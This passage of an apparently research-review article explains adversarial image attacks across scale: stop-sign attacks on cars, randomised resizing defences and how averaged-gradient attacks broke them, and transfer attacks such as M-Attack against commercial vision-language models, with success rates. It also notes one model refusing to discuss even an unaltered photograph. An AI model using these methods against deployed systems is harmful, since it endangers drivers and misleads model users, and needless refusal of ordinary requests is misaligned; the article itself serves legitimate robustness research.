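| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average over distances | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach (estimate) | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

Each of the three attacks works poorly over some range of distances, and that range is different for FTE than for the other two. The weakest distance matters more than the average for an attack meant to hide a sign. RP2's figures also exactly match the miss rates from the 2023 study, so its apparent success beyond 20 m comes from distances at which YOLO v2 also missed the clean sign.

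The estimates assume that an attack's chance of working at one moment doesn't depend on whether it worked at the last. If an attack that works at one moment is more likely to work at the next, the chance of hiding the sign is higher than the formula gives. Memory also can't fully explain why attacks failed on real cars. The one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that two attacks fooled did remember them. Differences between the cars' detectors probably matter at least as much as memory.

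By the same calculation, designing for many distances may add little to an attack's overall success. One attack that creates a false stop sign puts a pattern for short distances at the centre of a larger pattern for long distances. In the researchers' reproduction, this raised success in every distance range, by 22% on average. But the estimated chance of fooling the whole system rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already worked somewhere along the approach.

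False signs have since fooled commercial systems. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look to people like logos or graffiti but that a detector classifies as a traffic sign. Combining the generator with EOT took fewer EOT iterations than methods that adjust individual pixels. The attack succeeded 83.3% of the time on average across different distances, angles and lighting, and 97% of the time against the sign-recognition systems of two production vehicles.

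These pictures are not small changes to an existing image, so they don't show that an inconspicuous perturbation would work on the same cars. Ma and colleagues also tested the effect on driving, but in a simulator rather than in the production cars. Their false signs caused unnecessary emergency stops in every run, while the older attacks caused none.

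## Can random rescaling protect a classifier?

If enlarging an image by a fraction of a percent can undo an ordinary attack, a defender could rescale every incoming image by a random amount before classifying it. The attacker would then have to choose a perturbation without knowing the rescaled size. Two groups proposed such defences in late 2017 and presented them in 2018 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

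### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, built the simpler of the two. Their defence takes an image 299 pixels wide, resizes it to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, and places it at a random position on a black square 331 pixels wide. An image of width r can sit in 331 − r + 1 positions from left to right and as many from top to bottom, so the number of possible patterns is

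Σ (331 − r + 1)² for r from 299 to 330 = 12,528

The network needs no retraining. With the defence, Inception v3 still correctly labelled 97.3% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly without it.

Xie and colleagues tested attackers who knew nothing of the defence, those who prepared for one fixed pattern, and those who prepared for 21 fixed patterns covering five sizes. They did not test an attack prepared for all 12,528 patterns, which they called "computationally impossible" and thought might never converge. The table gives the share of images that Inception v3 classified correctly. The last column is based on a subset of 500 images.

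| Attack | No defence | Defended, attacker unaware | Defended, attack on 1 pattern | Defended, attack on 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method, ε = 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack take many steps to look for a small perturbation that causes an error. As in Luo's cropping experiments, such perturbations are barely strong enough to work, so the near-complete recovery of accuracy is weak evidence that rescaling protects against larger ones. The small perturbations are so fragile that when Xie and colleagues computed Carlini–Wagner attacks at 330 pixels and tested them at 331, a zoom of only 1.003, accuracy returned to 97.8%.

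The defence did much worse against perturbations prepared for 21 patterns. Against the fast method, the defended network did no better than the undefended one. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations left 0.6% accuracy on those 21 patterns but 62.9% on freshly drawn ones, because they had overfitted to the fixed set.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest at the NIPS machine-learning conference, records that Xie's team came second in the defence track. Their entry put the random layers in front of an adversarially trained network and scored 0.924 against 156 attacks, while the same kind of network alone scored 0.773. But every defence had to classify the images from all the attacks, so the score doesn't measure robustness to an attack built for this defence.

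### Cropping, compressing and rebuilding the image

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five ways of cleaning an image before classification:

- cutting out 30 random squares, each 90 pixels wide, enlarging them to the full 224 pixels and averaging the network's predictions
- reducing each colour value to 3 bits, or eight levels
- JPEG compression
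- dropping a random half of the pixels and filling in the smoothest image consistent with the rest (total variation minimisation)
- rebuilding the image from small patches of clean photographs (quilting)

The random crops are a rescaling defence that zooms in by a factor of about 2.5. When the network was not retrained for any of the transformations, averaging over crops gave the correct label for 40–60% of attacked images, compared with 30–40% for total variation minimisation and quilting. The best possible result was 76%, the network's accuracy on clean images. Guo, Rana and colleagues noted that the network had already trained on random crops, which may explain part of the difference.

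The attackers in these tests knew the network's parameters but not that the defender would transform the images. Guo, Rana and colleagues still expected total variation minimisation and quilting to resist better-informed attackers, because both are random and hard to differentiate. They reasoned that randomness forces the attacker to find one perturbation that works for a distribution of images. This is harder than fooling the network on a single image, but EOT can find such a perturbation.

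### Averaging over the defender's random choices

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked both defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They assumed the attacker knows the network and the distribution of the random transformations, but not which transformation the defender will draw. To attack the resizing and padding defence, they put the random layers in front of Inception v3, drew new patterns at every step and averaged the gradients.

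An attacker can target 12,528 patterns without testing them all at once. According to a later account by Gao and colleagues, the attack ran for 1,000 steps with 30 samples per step. That makes 30,000 draws in total, or about 2.4 per pattern on average.

| Defence | Budget | Accuracy in the earlier tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ε = 0.031 | 32.8% | 0.0% |
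| Strongest of the five input transformations | Perturbation's length is 1% of the image's | over 60% | 0% |

The new attacks also made the network predict a randomly chosen target class every time, which is harder than the untargeted attacks in the original tests. For resizing and padding, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten of ten random draws. An image that fooled it on 95% of draws would pass that test only about 60% of the time. A larger budget can't explain the fall from 32.8% either, because Xie's group obtained that figure with a budget of 10/255, or about 0.039, slightly more than the new attacks' 0.031.

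Some of the five input transformations need a second technique. If software rounds a pixel value to one of eight levels, raising it from 0.30 to 0.31 usually leaves the rounded value alone, so the true gradient is zero and the attacker learns nothing from it. But rounding also leaves the image looking much the same. Writing g for the transformation and f for the network, g(x) ≈ x, so the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

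∇ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker applies the real transformation in the forward pass, then computes gradients as if it had left the image unchanged. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this "backward pass differentiable approximation". They used it against bit reduction and JPEG compression, and combined it with EOT against total variation minimisation and quilting. They needed only EOT against random cropping and rescaling.

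Both defences rely on gradient masking: their gradients do not lead the attacker to adversarial examples, even though such examples exist nearby. The gradient for one random size is accurate for that size but can be misleading about the others. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found masking in seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defences they studied, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

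They also listed symptoms of masking, such as a single-step attack beating attacks with many steps. Xie's results show this symptom, since the single-step fast method left 32.8% accuracy on 21 patterns while the many-step Carlini–Wagner attack left 62.9%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Carlini–Wagner attack tries to keep its perturbation small while the fast method uses the largest one allowed. Still, the result was a reason to try a stronger attack before trusting the defence.

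The 0.0% result is for ordinary Inception v3 with random resizing and padding. The competition entry instead used an adversarially trained network, which kept 86.1% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack on 21 patterns. The 0.0% result doesn't show how that network would perform under averaged gradients.

The attacker's task was not especially demanding, because a defender can only use transformations that the classifier tolerates. Xie et al. enlarged images by at most about 10%, since wider resizing would have hurt accuracy on clean images. Athalye et al.'s thousand altered photographs withstood a wider range of rescaling, together with rotation and noise.

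### Many randomised defences are not very random

After 2018, researchers commonly assumed that a random defence defeats standard attacks and forces the attacker to use EOT. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption by repeating earlier successful attacks with one random sample per step instead of many, and adjusting the number and size of the steps. The table shows three of the five defences tested. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of the network instead of changing the image.

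| Defence | Gradients computed with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradients computed without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

An attack broke random resizing and padding with 200 gradient computations, 150 times fewer than the 2018 attack used. These attacks only had to make the classifier err, not produce a chosen label. Without expectation over transformation (EOT), attacks on the other two defences succeeded 98.4% and 96.1% of the time.

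One sample per step is enough because each step draws a new random transformation, so many small steps together approximate an average over many draws. Xie's attack on one pattern also used one sample per step, but it used the same one every time. Redrawing the pattern probably explains much of the difference in results, though the two groups also used different attack algorithms and limits on the perturbation.

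A defence that rotates every image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction did no better. With 50 gradient computations in total, Gao and colleagues succeeded on every image, whether they took 50 steps with one sample each or 10 steps with five. Targeted attacks succeeded 99.0% of the time in both versions.

EOT helps when the randomness is large enough. Gao and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is half the range of pixel values. A targeted attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of 10 samples each, and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one sample each. Both versions used 1,000 gradients in total. The tests in *DRIFT*, where extra samples strengthened the attack, also fit this pattern.

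Defenders have responded by adding more randomness. A defence called BaRT draws from 25 kinds of transformation, each with its own random settings. It lasted about three years, until Sitawarin and colleagues broke it in 2022 with a more complicated attack.

### What happens when the network learns to tolerate the randomness?

More randomness creates a problem for the defender as well, because the network starts to misclassify clean images. The usual remedy is to train it on randomly transformed images until it gives the same answer whatever the transformation. Gao and colleagues argue that this undoes the protection. If F is the classifier and t a random transformation, perfect invariance means

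F(t(x)) = F(x) for every t and every x

A classifier with this property gives the same labels with the defence as without it, so an attacker can ignore the defence entirely.

Gao and colleagues give a theoretical example in which each input is a single number. One class centres on −1 and the other on +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier picks the class from the input's sign. The attacker may move the input by ε towards the wrong side. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. They then restore the lost accuracy, first by retraining the classifier and then by taking a majority vote over many random draws.

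They measure robustness as the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack. The table uses their formulas with ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, and its last column is the product of the first two.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those that survive the attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
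| Same, after retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Same, with majority vote as well | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

In this example, adding the random number makes the classifier wrong more often before any attack and lowers the share of all inputs that it gets right under attack. The rise in measured robustness from 82.2% to 85.7% is an artefact of the measure. The rise shrinks as the classifier recovers its accuracy, and it disappears when a majority vote restores the original classifier. The share of all inputs classified correctly under attack stays lower until then.

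Experiments on photographs showed the same conflict. Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to a ten-class subset of ImageNet and trained the network on the transformed images. Accuracy on clean images rose above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. When the defence was high levels of random noise, targeted attacks almost never worked before the network was trained to handle noise, but they worked far more often afterwards.

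This argument is a particular problem for rescaling as a defence. Networks trained on ImageNet learn from objects at many sizes, so Inception v3 lost less than 3% of its accuracy when Xie's random layers were added without retraining. By Gao's reasoning, this small loss, which had looked like an advantage, was a sign that the defence could do little against an attacker who took it into account.

The disagreement is about attackers who know the distribution of the defence's random transformations and can optimise against it. Gao and colleagues accept that randomness hinders an attacker who knows little about the transformations and can submit only a few images. They also exempt randomised smoothing from their criticism, because it uses random noise to prove a limit on how easily a classifier's answer can change.

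### Does it help to combine many networks?

A defender can also train a separate network for each transformation and combine their predictions. If an attack fools some of the networks, the rest might outvote them. Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) studied such an ensemble in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*. Other researchers had proposed 72 transformations for it.

Liao and colleagues split the transformations into reversible ones, such as shifts, flips and right-angle rotations, and irreversible ones, such as stretching, compression and blurring. For the reversible group, they ran PGD against a single network, reversed the transformation and gave the resulting image to the whole ensemble, whose accuracy fell to about 33% on average. Ensembles of networks trained on irreversible transformations kept about 50% accuracy. Adding more networks made little difference, so they concluded that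 the irreversible transformations provided most of the limited robustness.

Part of that advantage may come from the attacks they used. They thought it was too hard to carry a perturbation back through an irreversible transformation, so they used attacks that transfer from one network to another. But an attacker can pass gradients back through a rescaling without reversing it, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had attacked JPEG compression by treating its slope as 1. The 50% is therefore an upper limit on these ensembles' robustness, and a better attack might lower it.

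### A defence that uses several resolutions at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) gives the network several sizes of each image at once, instead of choosing one at random. Fort and Lakshminarayanan worked with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of photographs 32 pixels wide, with 10 and 100 classes respectively. Their software copies each photograph at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges the smaller copies to full size and stacks all four into one input with 12 colour channels.

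The four resolutions are fixed, but each copy gets its own random noise, shift of up to 3 pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from human vision, in which the eye constantly makes tiny movements and sees an object at varying levels of blur.

The other half of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer of ResNet152, a deep image network. When they altered an image to fool the final layer, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still predicted the original class. For example, the last few layers might classify an altered image of a dog as a car, while the others still classify it as a dog.

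They devised a rule called CrossMax to combine the layers' predictions. With an ordinary mean, one badly fooled layer can outweigh the rest, as in this invented example with three layers and three classes.

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer B | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer C, fooled by the attack | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −3 |

CrossMax works in three stages:

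1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores, so that every layer's favourite class has a score of 0. Layer C becomes (−20, −19, 0).
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it. Only the dog column changes, rising by 2.
3. For each class, take one of the middle scores instead of the average. With three layers this is the second highest, and "cat" wins. The released code takes the third highest across many layers.

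Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their defence against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with ε = 8/255. They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 when combining three copies of the whole system, and 53.1% and 46.3% with a single copy. The best published results at the time, 73.7% and 42.7%, came from adversarially trained networks, whereas this defence needed no adversarial training.

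They used the version of AutoAttack designed for randomised models, and thought it very unlikely that CrossMax was masking gradients. Another, more unusual piece of evidence was that an image optimised towards a class often looked like that class to a person, instead of like noise. They suggested that a model whose adversarial examples make sense to people will also be robust.

### The attack, its error and the correction

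In November 2024, Jie Zhang and three colleagues reported an attack that reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero. Fort (2025) documented a mistake in their code in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. PGD should clip each image to within ε (here 8/255) of the original photograph, but each round clipped it to within ε of the previous round's result, so the total change could grow by 8/255 every round. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Over 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, which is 20 times the limit and more than half the full range of pixel values. Zhang's group said in their correction that the change was 10 times the limit, which is close to the 83/255 that Fort measured in one of their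 images.

Zhang's group acknowledged the error in December, thanked Fort for finding it, and joined researchers who had been testing the same defence separately. Their corrected report is *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024). To avoid repeating the mistake, they saved the finished images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

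They first looked for signs of gradient masking. When they plotted the loss for small changes to an image, the surface was full of spikes that would trap a gradient method. Switching off the randomness made it much smoother, and averaging over random draws removed the larger spikes. They also modified the classifier so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack code found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the original claim.

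They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at ε = 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + replace CrossMax with a mean while optimising | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more EOT samples and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

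Replacing CrossMax with the mean when computing the perturbation lowered accuracy by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. Adding EOT lowered it by only 5 and 3 points. The finished image still had to fool the full defence, including CrossMax, so CrossMax had made adversarial examples harder to find using gradients but had not removed them.

The design of CrossMax suggests why. A mean passes the gradient back through every layer, while CrossMax passes it only through the few scores it selects, and that selection can change whenever the image does. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described this as an advantage because the attacker's target keeps changing. This is a problem for gradient methods, but the attacker can avoid it by optimising against the mean instead.

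The EOT row makes averaging look less important than it was. The last row also includes up to 100 EOT samples per step, and Zhang and colleagues call a sufficiently large number of samples crucial. The order of the rows matters too, because plain PGD with 500 steps already averages over many random draws. Still, handling the randomness was enough for the 2018 attacks on rescaling, but not here. Most of this defence's apparent robustness depended on a rule for combining answers, which a test that handled only the randomness would not have revealed.

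The researchers who had worked separately developed a second attack, which reached similar figures of 13.8% and 15.9%. Taking the better of the two attacks for each image gave 10.9% and 13.6%. Sampling only 100 images gives these figures a standard error of about 3 points, far too small to explain a fall from 61.8%.

### How much robustness is left?

Fort argues that the defence remains meaningfully robust when attacks stay within the budget. Using a stronger model that combines all 54 layers of ResNet152, he measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues had attacked models trained with the public demonstration code because the stronger models were not available.

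The two results are closer than the dispute suggests. Fort was right that the first attack broke the rules and that accuracy does not fall to zero. The corrected figures of 11.3% and 13.8% are well above what an undefended network would be expected to keep. But they are far below the original claims, and far below the 73.7% and 42.7% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan listed for the best adversarially trained networks. Even if Fort's stronger model keeps a little over 20%, that is less than half of the reported 48%. His figure is also preliminary, and he does not say how many images he tested or how hard he tuned the attack.

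Fort also argues that if a person no longer sees an image's original content, the image isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, and counting it as a failure of the model is unfair. He found that properly bounded attacks on the stronger model often changed what people saw. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two altered images, a house that the model labelled "road" and a sea that it labelled "mountain". Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same labels as the model.

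This is a reasonable objection to a fixed per-pixel budget, particularly for images only 32 pixels wide. The evidence for it is thin, though, since Fort chose the two images and the viewers picked from a limited list. The objection would also have to apply to many of the successful attacks to support the original figures. On CIFAR-100, attacks lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 13.8%. To bring it back up to 47.9%, about two-thirds of those successful attacks would have to change what people see.

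Neither side reports that share. Zhang and colleagues examined some of their altered images and found that a few resembled the new class, such as a cat that now looked more like a dog, while others did not. They also point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, which proved only slightly robust even though its perturbations made sense to people. Asking people to label a random sample of the successful attacks, without giving them a short list of answers, would show how many of them Fort's objection applies to.

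## Can the attack succeed without access to the model?

The attackers who broke the rescaling defences had the weights of the networks they attacked. A company that offers its model only through a website keeps the weights private, so an outsider can't compute the model's gradients directly. They could estimate the gradient from the model's answers to many slightly different images, but this takes a lot of queries. A transfer attack needs fewer, because the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights they have. They then submit the finished image to the private model in the hope that it makes the same mistake.

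### Stronger attacks can transfer worse

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations on Inception v3 with a budget of 15/255 and tested whether they transferred to other networks. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that every network in the test classified correctly, and counted any wrong label as a success.

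The single-step fast method fooled Inception v3 on 64.6% of the photographs and Inception v4, a later design, on 23.5%. An iterative attack fooled Inception v3 on 99.9% but Inception v4 on 14.8%. Xie's group attributed the iterative attack's weaker transfer to overfitting, in which many steps make the perturbation depend on details of one network's weights, much as a network can memorise its training photographs. Kurakin had found a similar reversal with printed photographs, where the iterative attack was stronger than the fast method on the original files but weaker after printing.

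Input diversity, the remedy from Xie's group, varies the image during the optimisation. At each step, with a probability of one half, the attacker resizes the image to a random width between 299 and 329 pixels and pads it to 330, adding a blank border at random. The attacker then takes an ordinary signed gradient step. The group had proposed almost the same operation as a defence only months earlier.

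The table gives the success rates of perturbations computed on Inception v3. The last column is for an adversarially trained network.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| Iterative | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, random resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
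| Iterative, momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| Iterative, both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 7.0% |

Random resizing more than doubled the iterative attack's success rate on the two ordinary networks, and it still helped when the attack already used momentum. The attacks rarely fooled the adversarially trained network, but they succeeded more often when the perturbations were computed on several surrogates at once. When Xie and colleagues used six other networks as surrogates, the attack with momentum fooled the adversarially trained network 15.8% of the time without resizing and 39.4% with it.

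Adding random resizing to the attack raised its average success rate from 66.4% to 73.0% on six models from the NIPS 2017 competition. This understates the gain in transfer, because the attacker used three of the six models as surrogates. On the other three, which were the competition's best defences, the average rose from about 36% to 51%.

The largest increase, from 45.7% to 69.8%, was against the group's own random-resizing defence. The attack used nearly the same transformation as that defence, so part of the gain may come from having been optimised over similar random changes. The rise from 46.6% to 64.4% against a defence that combined JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming is somewhat better evidence of general transfer.

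### Resizing for transfer is different from resizing for distance

An attacker preparing for a change of view wants the surrogate model to mislabel the adversarial image under most transformations. Transfer requires the private model to mislabel the image, which may reach that model at exactly the expected size.

An image that must fool a camera at many distances has to be optimised over rescalings that cover those distances. For transfer, the resizing only has to stop the perturbation from relying on quirks of one network at one resolution. Its range needn't match the sizes at which the image will be seen, so a high transfer rate is not evidence of scale invariance. Xie and colleagues, for example, enlarged images by at most about 10% and did not test them at other viewing distances.

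They drew the same contrast with EOT, and added that their method doesn't average over several views at each step. This difference matters less than it seems, because redrawing one transformation at every step can have much of the same effect as averaging, as Gao's group later showed for random defences.

Xie's group suggested, but did not test, an explanation for why tolerance of small resizings should help an attack on a different network. Under this hypothesis, networks trained on the same photographs draw similar boundaries between classes. A perturbation that survives small changes lies within a larger region of wrong answers, which is more likely to overlap with such a region in another network.

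The benefit also depends on the surrogate. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that random resizing can reduce transfer when the surrogate is adversarially robust, although researchers had generally treated such transformations as helpful with any surrogate. Robust networks presumably have fewer brittle patterns for a perturbation to overfit, which would explain why resizing helps less but not why it reduces transfer.

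### When "scale" means brightness

Lin and colleagues extended the comparison with overfitting by likening the surrogate to the training data, the private model to the test data, and the altered image to the weights being trained. More training data helps a network generalise, so more surrogates should help a perturbation transfer.

Training extra networks takes a lot of compute, so they made new ones from the network they had, f. If a transformation T barely changes the loss of f on ordinary images, then f(T(x)) behaves like another classifier that works about as well. They call this "model augmentation". It uses the same construction as the stochastic ensemble, for a different purpose.

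Their transformation divides every pixel value by a power of two:

S_i(x) = x / 2ⁱ, for i = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

The attack averages the gradients from five copies of the image, which differ in brightness but have the same width and height. To check that the loss stays stable across such copies, the researchers multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 photographs by factors from 0.1 to 2.0. The average loss on four networks hardly changed between 0.1 and 1.3. The darkest copy in the attack uses a factor of 1/16, or 0.0625, which is slightly below the range they tested. They did not know why the loss was so stable, but suspected the normalisation steps inside the networks.

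Perturbations computed on Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255 fooled Inception v4 in 52.6% of cases without the darkened copies and 76.0% with them. Using the copies also increased the number of gradients per step from one to five, so the comparison doesn't hold computation constant.

The strongest version combined the darkened copies with random resizing, small shifts and a form of momentum that looks one step ahead. Its perturbations, computed on four ordinary networks, fooled three adversarially trained ones 93.5% of the time on average, compared with 79.6% for an earlier attack that used only the resizing and shifts. Without using the defence's gradients, it also succeeded 91.3% of the time against the random-resizing defence that had come second in the NIPS competition. That defence had an adversarially trained network behind its random layers.

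### Crops and rescalings against models that read images

A vision-language model accepts a picture along with text and answers in words. It has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker needs another way to state the target. The usual way is to use an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures the similarity:

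cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The attacker chooses a target picture and changes the original image until its embedding is close to the target's. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added random crops to this procedure in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, which introduced M-Attack. At each step, they crop a random part of the altered image, enlarge it to full size, and raise its similarity to the target picture, averaged over several public encoders. They then submit the finished image to closed models.

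Without crops, the altered image came closest to the target picture on the attacker's own encoders but worked worst on the closed models, which is good evidence of overfitting. Rotations and shifts, which also change the part of the picture that the encoder receives, worked fairly well in place of crops. Random colour changes worked much less well.

*MAA* (2025) uses a similar idea against openly available vision-language models. It enlarges the altered image and passes it to the surrogate model one section at a time, so that the perturbation relies less on patterns specific to that model.

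### What counted as a success

Li and colleagues asked each closed model to describe both the altered image and the target picture. A language model then scored how similar the two descriptions were from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. They also labelled each target picture with several keywords and measured how many appeared, in some form, in the description of the altered image. The table gives results for 100 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

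| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | More than half the keywords | All the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 16% | 3% |

The claim of more than 90% success on three OpenAI models is based on the first column. The threshold of 0.3 is lenient, since the judge's instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar". On a larger set of 1,000 images, the success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5 and 39.9% at 0.7. So the attack often replaced the general subject of the picture but less often reproduced the target closely.

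The result still means something despite the lenient threshold. An older attack that barely transfers scored only 2% on GPT-4o under the same rule, so the judge rarely gave unrelated descriptions a score above 0.3.

Smaller perturbation budgets sharply reduced the success rate. On GPT-4o, it fell from 95% at 16/255 to 82% at 8/255 and 26% at 4/255. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fell from 29% to 5% and then 1%. Models that reason at length before answering were no more resistant than the others. Li's group suggested this was because the reasoning takes place in text, after the same vision component has already misread the picture.

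### Did later models change the result?

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) reports results for M-Attack and a related method, FOA-Attack, on newer models.

| Model | M-Attack | 95% confidence interval | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 90.2–98.4% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 72.2–87.5% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 4.8–16.2% | 20% |

Li's main result therefore held on a later OpenAI model, and the large gap between developers remained. The intervals are about as wide as expected for a sample of about 100 images. The rates also depend on an automated judge, although the paper compares its verdicts with those of people.

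OpenAI's next generation of models seems harder to fool. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents an improved version of M-Attack and tests it on six commercial models. The attack succeeded least often on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, at rates of 60–61%. When the perturbation was limited to 4/255, every transfer attack in the comparison was weak on these two models. These rates may not hold for later versions because companies keep updating their models, according to the paper.

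It also identifies a weakness in the original method, which draws one crop per step. Two crops that share most of their area can have nearly perpendicular gradients, so a small step along one gradient barely advances the attack on the other crop. The direction from a single crop is therefore noisy, and the improved method looks for gradients that agree across crops. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier attacks transfer poorly because of a different kind of overfitting, which comes from using only the surrogate's final layer.

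Low success rates on Claude models are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. When Li and colleagues removed one of their three surrogate encoders, success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26% to 3%, while on GPT-4o it fell only from 95% to 91%. The result depended heavily on how well the surrogates matched the private model. FOA-Attack also did better than M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A failed transfer shows that one perturbation didn't work, but someone with access to the weights might still find another that does.

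### Building the perturbation at several resolutions

Before M-Attack, Fort and Lakshminarayanan had turned the idea behind their multi-resolution defence into an attack. They wrote the perturbation as a sum of layers, each with its own resolution, enlarged to the full width of 224 pixels:

P = U₁P₁ + U₂P₂ + … + U₂₂₄P₂₂₄

P_r is a picture r pixels wide, and U_r enlarges it. They optimised all the layers together on public encoders, adding random shifts and noise, to bring the image closer to a chosen text or picture.

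The full-resolution layer could produce any pattern by itself, so the extra layers don't allow any new perturbations. They change which one the optimiser finds. If g is the gradient with respect to the full image, one step of length α on every layer changes the image by

α · (U₁U₁ᵀ + U₂U₂ᵀ + … + U₂₂₄U₂₂₄ᵀ) · g

The single pixel in the coarsest layer adds up the slopes of all 50,176 positions in its colour channel. In the coarse layers, neighbouring slopes cancel when their signs differ and reinforce each other when they match, so broad patterns grow faster than fine ones. Using all the layers, with noise and shifts, produced recognisable pictures of the target, whereas a full-resolution perturbation alone looked like noise.

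The researchers tested transfer by asking GPT-4, Bing Copilot, Claude 3 and Gemini Advanced what each of two pictures showed. The first was a sea turtle altered so that models would recognise it as "a cannon". With a perturbation budget of 20/255, all four models still described a turtle. At 30/255, all but Gemini Advanced described a cannon, and at 70/255 Gemini Advanced described a cannon fired by a turtle in a red jacket.

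The second image was a photograph of Stephen Hawking, altered so that models would identify it as a Rick Astley music video. At a perturbation size of 30/255, GPT-4 named the song, while Claude 3 and Bing Copilot described someone singing with a microphone. Gemini Advanced refused to discuss any version, including the unaltered photograph.

Two pictures are enough to show that such transfer can happen, but not how often it does. Transfer began at a budget nearly twice the 16/255 that Li's group used. At the largest budget, some models called the turtle picture an artistic rendering of a cannon. People might see a cannon in it too, in which case it would no longer be an adversarial example.

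Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe these images as early versions of jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model break its safety rules. They present the images as a counterexample to earlier work in which image jailbreaks failed to transfer. But making a model misdescribe a turtle is different from making it break its rules, so both findings could be right.

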